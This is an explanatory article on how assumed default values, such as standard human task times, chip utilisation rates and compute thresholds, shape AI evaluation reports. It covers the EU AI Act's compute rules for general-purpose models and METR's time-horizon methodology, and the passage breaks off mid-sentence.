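# Default values in reports of AI capability and safety

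## What a default value is and what it stands in for

A default value is a value fixed in advance for use in a calculation or claim when no measured value is available or the rules do not allow one. Chemical regulators and carbon accountants have long used such values and call them default values. People who report on AI systems seldom use the term, but their reports often rely on the same kind of number: a standard time for a person to do a task, an assumed share of a chip's top speed, or a human test score that stays the same from one model to the next.

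In an invented example, a company tests an AI system on a bookkeeping task, and the system finishes in 10 minutes. Nobody at the company has timed a person on that task, so the writer of the report takes a figure of 60 minutes from a standard table and reports a sixfold speed-up. Some months later, the company times its own bookkeepers and finds that they need 30 minutes. The measured speed-up is threefold, although the system has not become any slower.

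The difference comes entirely from the numerator. The table could still be correct, because 60 minutes may be a fair average over many firms and this firm may employ quick bookkeepers. But a reader who sees only "six times faster" cannot tell that one of the two numbers was measured with a stopwatch and the other was taken from a table.

A **measured value** comes from observing the particular system, task or population that the claim is about. The 10 minutes and the 30 minutes are measured, while the 60 minutes is a default value. An **estimate** is a judgement or calculation that someone makes for the particular case without directly observing the quantity. If the head of bookkeeping had looked at the task and guessed 45 minutes, that would have been an estimate, and the report would have claimed a speed-up of 4.5. Neither an estimate nor a default involves watching anybody work, but they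 go wrong in different ways. The guess of 45 minutes would have taken this task into account, but the guesser could have skewed it towards a welcome answer. The default of 60 minutes was set without regard to this task, so nobody at the company could skew it, though they could still choose whether to use it.

European Union law on biofuels makes nearly the same distinctions. *Directive (EU) 2018/2001* (2018) defines an "actual value" as the greenhouse gas saving of a specific production process, a "typical value" as an estimate for a whole production pathway, and a "default value" as a number derived from the typical value by pre-determined factors. In certain circumstances, a producer may use the default value in place of the actual one. The parallel is imperfect because a typical value describes a class of fuels, whereas the bookkeeper's guess concerned one task. Even the actual value is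 calculated, using a method the directive prescribes.

In AI, too, "measured" is a matter of degree. Most claims about what a model can do come from a **benchmark**, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability, though developers usually present it as a direct measurement. Nearly all evaluators report the average share of correct answers, and so in effect assume that every question is equally informative about the ability. Under a different statistical model, two systems with the same average can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions each got wrong. A measured score therefore depends on assumptions, but it still differs from the 60 minutes in the table because somebody ran the system and recorded what happened.

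### Numbers, test conditions and classifications

In the simplest case, a default sets a number in a formula, such as the human time in the bookkeeping example. That time is also a **human baseline**, meaning the human score or completion time against which a report compares an AI result. A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since whether 10% on a test is strong or weak depends on how well people do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that the baseline itself should be statistically robust. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

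Another default value is used to estimate **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer who has not counted the operations can multiply the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips are assumed to have reached. If the developer uses a standard 40% for that share but the true figure was 30%, the estimate will be a third too high, even if the other numbers are accurate.

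A default can also fix a test condition, which is harder to spot because the condition is not a term in the calculation. One such condition is the **harness**, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory and records its answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote a harness for itself, and its accuracy rose by 0.17 to 0.22 over its score on the same questions with no harness. A report that gives the accuracy but not the harness therefore omits a condition that can change the score by around 20 percentage points. The higher score is not necessarily the truer one, because the strongest harnesses in that study turned regularities of the benchmark into fixed procedures, which may be of little use on work that lacks those regularities.

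Safety scores also change with test conditions, though not always the same conditions that affect accuracy. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared identical items in multiple-choice and open-ended form and found that changing the format alone shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, and two of the three harnesses had limited effects in the pooled results. The small harness effect on safety is compatible with the larger one on accuracy, because the two studies measured different things. Nobody can therefore know in advance which test condition can be fixed and ignored without affecting the results.

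Jo and Wilson put the problem into an equation. For a question *i*, the observed score is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the shift due to how the question happens to be worded, r(h) the shift due to settings such as how much randomness the model's output has, g(c) the shift due to the surrounding context, and εᵢ is random error. An evaluator who repeats the test many times averages out the random error. The other terms stay. Fixing the settings and the context by convention holds those shifts steady from run to run, but does not make them zero, and a setting that suits one model may hobble another.

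**Elicitation** is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability, such as rewriting prompts, adding tools and adjusting settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may not display all its abilities under default settings. It also warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning that evaluators tune the set-up so closely to one test that they learn little about anything else from the result. It advises evaluators always to score answers the same way for every model, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. A standard prompt is a reasonable default for some purposes, but if it works badly on a given model, evaluators learn little about what that model could do with a better one.

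Finally, a default can set a classification that someone has to make while the evidence is missing. Much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns **uplift**, the increase in a person's ability to do something that comes from using an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the word when considering whether the added ability creates risk, for instance with chemical or biological weapons, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain. The paper avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the data may not show. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the AI with people who have existing tools, such as internet search. That takes participants and time, and meanwhile the developer must decide whether to treat the model as dangerous.

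When test results are inconclusive, what the developer does next follows some default rule, written or not. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a rule they find implicit in developers' safety plans. If evaluators cannot get a model to perform well on stand-in tasks, the developer assumes that it is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities and is therefore safe to deploy. They propose instead that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate in a high-risk case. Depending on the rule, one developer could therefore deploy a model while another with the same inconclusive results had to stop development. Neither rule adds knowledge about the model, but the choice between them determines who bears the consequences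 of the uncertainty.

### What defaults are good for, and what they cost

People accept a number that nobody measured mostly because measuring is expensive. Timing enough bookkeepers to get a steady average might cost more than the rest of the company's trial, and the network's guidance acknowledges that independent AI evaluators are often short of money and staff. The European Union's biofuel directive has defaults for a similar reason. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Definition of input data to assess GHG default emissions from biofuels* (2019), the directive's annexes list default and typical values to help companies declare the savings of their products. Article 31 of the directive lists the permitted ways of calculating a saving, starting with the default value.

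Using a default saves effort, but a default that is right on average is still somewhat wrong in nearly every individual case. In the invented example, it was off by a factor of two.

Defaults also make reports comparable. If D is the default human time, H the true human time and A the AI's time, the report gives D/A where the true speed-up is H/A, so every reported speed-up is the true one multiplied by D/H. If a rival system takes 20 minutes on the same task, the two systems have speed-ups of 6 and 3 using the table's 60 minutes, or 3 and 1.5 using the measured 30 minutes. The first system is twice as fast either way, because the same error affects both figures and cancels. The error does not cancel in a claim about a single system. A company that buys only above a fourfold speed-up would buy the first system if it used the default, but not if it used the measurement. Nor does the error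 cancel when two vendors report on different tasks, since the table may be too high for one task and too low for the other.

A shared value is useful for comparison only while it describes something real, and values go out of date. If the table dates from a time when bookkeepers typed in every invoice by hand, each year of better office software makes 60 minutes a less accurate estimate of the time people need. Every speed-up calculated from it then becomes a little more exaggerated, even if the AI hasn't changed.

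Fixing the number beforehand also makes it harder to pick one that flatters. A company that can choose freely among a table, a manager's guess and a quick trial with three slow volunteers will probably find a source that gives a sixfold speed-up. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI tests by asking evaluators to register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules publicly before a run, and to document how they expect the model to do against the baseline. Evaluators still choose the threshold, but they must do so before seeing the result. A default set by an outside body removes that choice too, which is a stronger protection if the body is competent.

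Readers can forget that a default value is an assumption. People repeat "sixfold" rather than "sixfold, if our bookkeepers are as slow as the table assumes" because it is shorter, and after a few repetitions the default of 60 minutes looks like a finding about human bookkeepers. This risk is greater in a field without settled habits of disclosure, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute in early 2026, described consistent practices in AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

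### Four questions to ask of any default

Whether a particular default deserves trust depends on how it came about and on what happens when better evidence turns up. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Who set the value?
2. Which way does it err?
3. Who may override it, and with what evidence?
4. Who revises it, and when?

A default value deserves more trust if the party that sets it does not gain from it and if outsiders can inspect the reasoning. The 60-minute default would deserve less trust if the table came from the vendor of the AI system. For biofuels, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, defines the inputs to the default calculations and publishes the assumptions behind them, so a producer who dislikes the result can at least see where it came from.

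A **conservative default** errs on the side of caution, usually against the interest of the reporting party. The European Union's directive gives a typical emissions saving of 67% and a default saving of 59% for sugar beet ethanol made in a plant that burns natural gas in a conventional boiler and recovers no biogas from its waste. A producer who relies on the default therefore declares 41% of the fossil fuel's emissions instead of the typical 33%, about a quarter more. A **favourable default** makes the reporting party's result look better than measurement would, even if nobody intends it to. The same value can err in either direction, depending on who uses it. The table's 60 minutes favours a company whose bookkeepers take 30 minutes and would be conservative for one whose bookkeepers take 90.

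An **override** is the replacement of a default by a measured or better-supported value, under a stated rule. The rule has to define what counts as good enough evidence and deal with selective reporting, such as a company timing its staff and publishing the result only when it beats the default in the table. The European Union's carbon border levy, which applies to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser, has an unusually explicit rule. *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), as amended in 2025, lets an importer of goods other than electricity declare either a default value or the plant's actual emissions, but an accredited verifier must check the actual figure. The Commission sets the default at the exporting country's average emission intensity plus a mark-up. Where it lacks reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest intensities. Importers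 without verified figures therefore tend to pay more, and an importer who buys from a clean plant has a reason to pay for verification.

The same regulation requires the Commission to revise the defaults "periodically", using the most up-to-date and reliable information, including data from exporting countries. When the European Commission (2023) published its first set for the levy's trial period, it committed to revising them in light of the first round of importers' reports and comments from producers inside and outside the Union. An importer's measurements therefore replace the default for that importer and also help correct it for importers who measured nothing.

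## Training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union's carbon levy uses the term "default values" for assumed emissions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and does not use the term, but it addresses a similar problem. Some duties under the Act depend on how capable an AI model is, and the developer has to know whether they apply before anyone has tested the model thoroughly. The Act therefore uses training compute as a proxy for capability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

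### Two thresholds

The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify **general-purpose AI models**, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The definition doesn't specify how much generality is enough. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, gives a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

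The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing well. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold is general-purpose because it has a wide range of abilities. The test is also not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

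The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is set in the Act itself and concerns **systemic risk**. This is risk specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must then also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

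Both thresholds classify a model when nobody has established what it can do. This makes them default values in a broad sense, though not in the narrow sense of a number that goes into a formula. The compute figure may be quite accurate, but inferring a model's abilities from it relies on an assumption about models in general.

### What evidence can rebut the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies allot computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. With the notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk and should not be classified as a model with systemic risk. Section 2.3.3 of the guidelines contains the rule for this override.

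The most direct way for a provider to contest the presumption is to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Providers who argue this should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast might come from a scaling analysis, in which a developer tests smaller models and extrapolates. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, including its architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how they processed the data, which tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can take in at once. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

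A provider can override this default with an estimate, because a forecast counts as evidence. The carbon levy is stricter and uses accredited verifiers, whereas under the AI Act the Commission judges the provider's arguments itself. But an importer's steel already exists, while an AI provider may have to argue about a model that it has not finished training.

The standard for rebutting the presumption also changes over time. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it says that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. As the best models improve, the provider of a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP should find the presumption easier to rebut. The presumption is harder to rebut for a model far above the threshold, since the Commission considers how far the model exceeds it.

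The Commission would reject a provider's argument that a highly capable model should be exempt because its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. It reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which somebody has to keep assessing and reducing. The provider can still use those safeguards to meet its duties.

The duties apply from when the model meets the condition for classification, and filing an argument against classification does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end only when it notifies the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This default is conservative for providers above the threshold, because a provider that produces no evidence stays in the stricter class.

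### Estimating training compute

To apply either threshold, a company needs a figure for its own training compute, and in an annex to the guidelines the European Commission describes two common ways to get one. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Training compute C is the product of the number of chips N, their running time L in seconds, each chip's top speed H in FLOP per second, and the utilisation U, the average share of that speed the chips reached.

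The second starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The approximation suits large dense transformers, language models of the usual design that use every parameter to process every token.

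The Commission applied these formulas to eight unnamed models to justify the 10²³ FLOP threshold. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it used about 7.5×10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold. Model C is less than a sixth of that size, with 600 million parameters, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it used about 1.3×10²³ FLOP and exceeds the threshold.

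Model B generates images, and for this one the Commission used the hardware formula. The model's published description gives 200,000 hours of use on A100 chips. The Commission assumed a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3×10¹⁴) × 0.5 = 1.08×10²³ FLOP

The guidelines round this to 10²³ FLOP. Model B reaches that threshold only if utilisation is at least about 46.3%. At 40%, with everything else the same, the result is 8.64×10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Whether Model B counts as evidence for a threshold of 10²³ therefore depends on the utilisation rate, which the Commission assumed without giving a source.

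Assuming 40% utilisation instead of 50% would change the result for only one of the eight models, putting two below the threshold instead of one. The Commission also used 50% for Model H, a language model with an estimated training compute of 6.5×10²³ FLOP, but that model would stay above the threshold at any utilisation over about 8%. The other six figures come from the second formula, which does not involve utilisation.

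For its own training run, a provider should enter the utilisation it achieved or expects to achieve, as 50% is not an official default. It can use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the provider of Model B assumed 50% utilisation and reported 1.08×10²³ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.6×10²² to 1.4×10²³. If it assumed 40% and reported 8.64×10²², the true figure could be as high as 1.12×10²³. The two reports are on opposite sides of the threshold, but each is within the other's permitted error.

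The same thing can happen at the 10²⁵ threshold. An honest estimate of 8×10²⁴ FLOP is acceptable even if the true figure is 1.04×10²⁵, so a model that should carry the presumption may escape it until better figures come in. The Commission reduces this risk by telling providers who start below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. "Best judgement" also rules out deliberately picking the low end, though an official would struggle to prove that a provider had done so. Providers have a separate duty to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which lets an official ask a provider that wrote "40%" in its file for the logs.

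Two careful companies could still disagree about which operations to count. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. If a company generates 100 artificial training examples, keeps the best 10 and never publishes the data, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count evaluations, or exploratory research that only taught its staff something. It may also leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another. A distilled model can therefore gain abilities from a far larger training run than the one in its own report.

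### The fallback for companies that modify a model

The guidelines also provide an official number to use in place of a missing one, a much closer parallel to the 60 minutes in the bookkeeping example. It applies to companies that further train somebody else's model.

The European Commission intends a company that modifies a model to become a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would have caught small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones.

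To apply the fraction, the company has to know the original model's compute. Paragraph 64 covers companies that can neither estimate it nor be expected to know it, for instance because the original provider never told them. They use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) for any other general-purpose model. These figures are the clearest case of default values in the Act's treatment of AI models, though the Commission does not call them that.

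Suppose a company uses 5×10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP. The modification used a twentieth of that, so the company is not a provider. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which the modification exceeds. The company then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and take on the duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

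If the original compute is C, the real threshold is C/3 and the fallback threshold is T/3, which is T/C times the real one. The default is therefore stricter than the real threshold when C is larger than T and laxer when C is smaller. The figures below are invented, except for the two values of T.

| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | A third of it | Fallback threshold | Effect of the default |
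|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, presumed from compute | 3×10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁴ | 30 times stricter |
| Ordinary general-purpose model | 5×10²⁴ | 1.7×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²² | 50 times stricter |
| Above 10²⁵, presumption rebutted | 2×10²⁵ | 6.7×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²² | 200 times stricter |
| Systemic risk, designated by the Commission | 4×10²⁴ | 1.3×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²⁴ | 2.5 times laxer |
| General-purpose despite low compute | 6×10²² | 2×10²² | 3.3×10²² | 1.7 times laxer |

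The default is strict for every model that the law presumes to carry systemic risk, since each of them by definition took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It is lax only in the exceptional case where the Commission designates a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If that model took 4×10²⁴ FLOP, a modification of 2×10²⁴ would be half the original training run and would count under the real rule. If the company making the modification did not know the original figure, the modification would not count under the default. This gap is awkward because the Commission would have designated the model precisely because its compute understated its importance.

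The third row of the table looks odd because persuading the Commission that a model is less dangerous than its compute suggests removes it from the systemic-risk class and lowers the fallback value for anyone modifying it a hundredfold. The consequences are lighter, however, because a company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own modification, with a copyright policy and a training summary for the data it added.

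A company can override the default with a reasonable estimate and doesn't need a certificate. For many openly published models, the estimate requires only the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the second formula. For example, Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade article, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama-3-405B at about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. A company modifying that model can therefore use a threshold of about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP instead of the default. The default matters more for models whose developers don't publish these details.

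The Commission may know a model's training compute even when a company modifying the model does not. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has to report the compute to two significant figures. Providers must also give documentation to companies that build on their models, but the Commission's FAQ lists items such as architecture, technical requirements and information about training data for it, not compute. The default therefore often replaces a number that the original provider and the Commission have but the modifying company lacks. Paragraph 64 contains no procedure for passing the number on, though a strict default gives the modifying company a reason to ask for it.

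The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and it describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

### How the Commission set and revised the values

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and took advice from member states and from experts assembled by the Joint Research Centre. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick, reports that the draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models. The final version raised it to 10²³. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original examples had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but that universities and non-profit groups had trained those models purely for research, so it decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. It therefore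 raised the threshold because it had changed the reference class, not because anyone had found an arithmetic error.

The rule for modified models changed more. Two other law firms' summaries of the draft, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* and Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, give a single fixed figure of roughly 3×10²¹ FLOP, a third of the proposed general-purpose threshold. Under that rule, a company could have become a provider by giving a very large model a little extra training. For the model of 3×10²⁶ FLOP in the example above, the draft figure is about 0.001% of the original compute. The Commission replaced the draft figure with the relative test and kept a fixed figure, ten times higher for ordinary models, only as the fallback.

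Critics object to using compute to measure risk at all. Digital Magazin argues that an efficient model can develop more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one that used more compute, just above the threshold. The Commission's rule for counting compute in distillation strengthens this objection because it excludes the compute used to train the parent model.

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends using it because nobody can write a complete list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose, whereas compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. Many companies have to run the check, including small ones. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models,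 had identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ level, with another 126 possibly above it. The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria and may take benchmarks into account later.

That is a good defence of compute as a first filter, but it depends on the corrections working. If a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is harmless, its provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk and has good reason to do so. If a model below the threshold is dangerous, the Commission can designate it, but the provider has no such reason to start that process. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk.

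The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation, so a given level of danger takes less compute to reach, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there is also a reason to raise it, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. As those use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends the details of a law, and its FAQ says that it must do so when technology requires.

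For much of 2026, it was unclear whether the Commission would update the compute threshold that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold as a priority, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) described a delegated act as tentatively scheduled. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed many other duties but left the provisions on general-purpose models to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) records that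 the lower threshold was still 10²³ FLOP at the end of July. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who do not comply.

A new threshold would also change the fallback for modified models, because paragraph 64 refers to whatever the threshold currently is. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the fallback for models with systemic risk would rise to 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and the company that spent 5×10²⁴ FLOP on its modification would no longer be a provider. A model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. Unless the Commission separately designated that model as having systemic risk, a company that modified it without knowing its training compute would face a fallback of 3.3×10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the present figure, but would have much lighter duties if its modification exceeded that amount.

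## Human task times in METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and reports the results in hours of human work. To do this, it needs to know how long each test task takes a person. For many of its tasks, including most of the long ones, no usable timing exists, so METR uses a researcher's estimate.

A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that METR estimates it can complete at a stated success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, so METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and METR doesn't use their working time in the calculation, so the figure does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours.

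### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR introduced its suite of 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

Barry explains how these marks become a number of hours in a METR note of March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

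p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. The other two quantities, h and β, describe the model. The curve passes through 50% at length h, and β sets how steeply it falls. The same equation is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

A hypothetical model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 has 4 to 1 odds of succeeding on a 2-hour task, or an 80% chance. On a 32-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

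METR looks for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, dividing by the square root of the family's size, so that 16 variations on one exercise count as much as four unrelated tasks. Once it has h and β, it can work out the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and the horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). The invented model therefore has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If its curve were flatter, with β = 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be 8 hours but its 80% horizon would drop to 30 minutes.

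Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so they aren't independent findings. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, points out in a METR note of January 2026 that a model can lower its own 80% horizon by getting better at hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

The odds depend only on the ratio of h to t. If every human time in the suite were twice its true value, the same passes and failures would give every model a horizon twice as long, with β unchanged. As in the bookkeeping example, a uniform error cancels when two models are compared. It also doesn't affect the doubling time of the horizons. Errors that differ between short and long tasks distort the results more.

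### Where the task lengths come from

METR times paid contractors on most of its tasks. The contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5.

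If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR also uses some times from trial runs that check whether a task works. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, but relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66) because timings were missing or unusable.

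These values are case-by-case estimates, not default values from a table, because somebody has looked at each task and judged how long it would take. METR sets rules in advance for when to use an estimate, how to average the timings and what to do with failed attempts. But once a task has a length, METR uses it for every model it tests until it revises the figure. In January 2026, it revised the human times of 26 tasks.

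Estimates are much more common among the long tasks. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, and METR had timed six of them. Long tasks are expensive to time because each attempt takes at least a day of a professional's work and may fail.

The extra tasks made the results look more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate in the new suite. But METR calculates the interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and treats the human times as exact, so the narrower interval reflects the larger sample of tasks and excludes any uncertainty about how long those tasks take people.

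METR's conventions also affect the times it does measure. Kwa calculates that ordinary averages would have made the human times about 25% longer. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out makes the models look weaker.

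The choice of people, by contrast, probably makes the times longer, because a contractor sees the task for the first time and lacks an employee's knowledge of the code and the project's history. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, and suggests reading a 2-hour task as 2 hours for a new hire or a freelancer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, cites an estimate that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster.

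The same essay compares METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. It estimates that models complete real tasks with 80% success when the tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The horizons it extrapolates from METR's results are 41 and 33 times longer. Slow contractors can explain only part of this gap. Work inside a company is also messier than METR's self-contained tasks, and the essay had to predict the horizons from another index of AI ability.

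Critics have objected to the human sample as well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls it "exceedingly small" and biased, and accuses METR of being less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. In his note from the same month, Kwa concedes that each timed task has few timings and that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors. He defends the choices as reasonable judgement calls and thinks applying them consistently mattered most.

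### How errors in the lengths distort the result

Barry used tasks with more than one source of information to estimate the size of the errors. If several people had finished a task, the spread of their times showed how much the time for a single attempt tends to vary. Barry also checked researchers' estimates of task length against the times of people who finished the tasks later.

About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. For a task with a true length of 8 hours, one estimate in five would be below 2 hours or above 32. Repeated timing reduces the error considerably. Under Barry's statistical model, if four people finish a task, the geometric mean of their times has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length.

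Even if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the longest listed times are probably too long on average, because a task can reach the top of the list either by being long or by being overestimated. For example, if 20 tasks each take 8 hours and researchers estimate some at 4 hours and a few at 20, every task listed at 20 hours is an overestimate. Real suites contain tasks of many lengths, but the same selection happens.

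A model that can do 8-hour tasks passes many of those wrongly listed at 20 hours, and METR's calculation counts these as 20-hour successes. This raises the model's success curve at long task lengths and lengthens its 50% horizon. A weaker model fails the 8-hour tasks whatever their listed length, so the error hardly affects its horizon. This fits Barry's finding that errors in task length had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

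The 80% horizon is more sensitive to underestimates of task time. When a researcher lists a long task as a short one and a model fails it, the model appears to have failed an easy task. This lowers the part of the curve from which METR reads the 80% horizon, for weak and strong models alike.

Nobody can remove the errors without knowing the true lengths. Barry instead used SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), a technique that makes data worse on purpose to find out how much the existing errors matter. The first step was to add random error to the task lengths, creating 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels, and to fit the curves again. The average change in a model's horizon then gave a trend:

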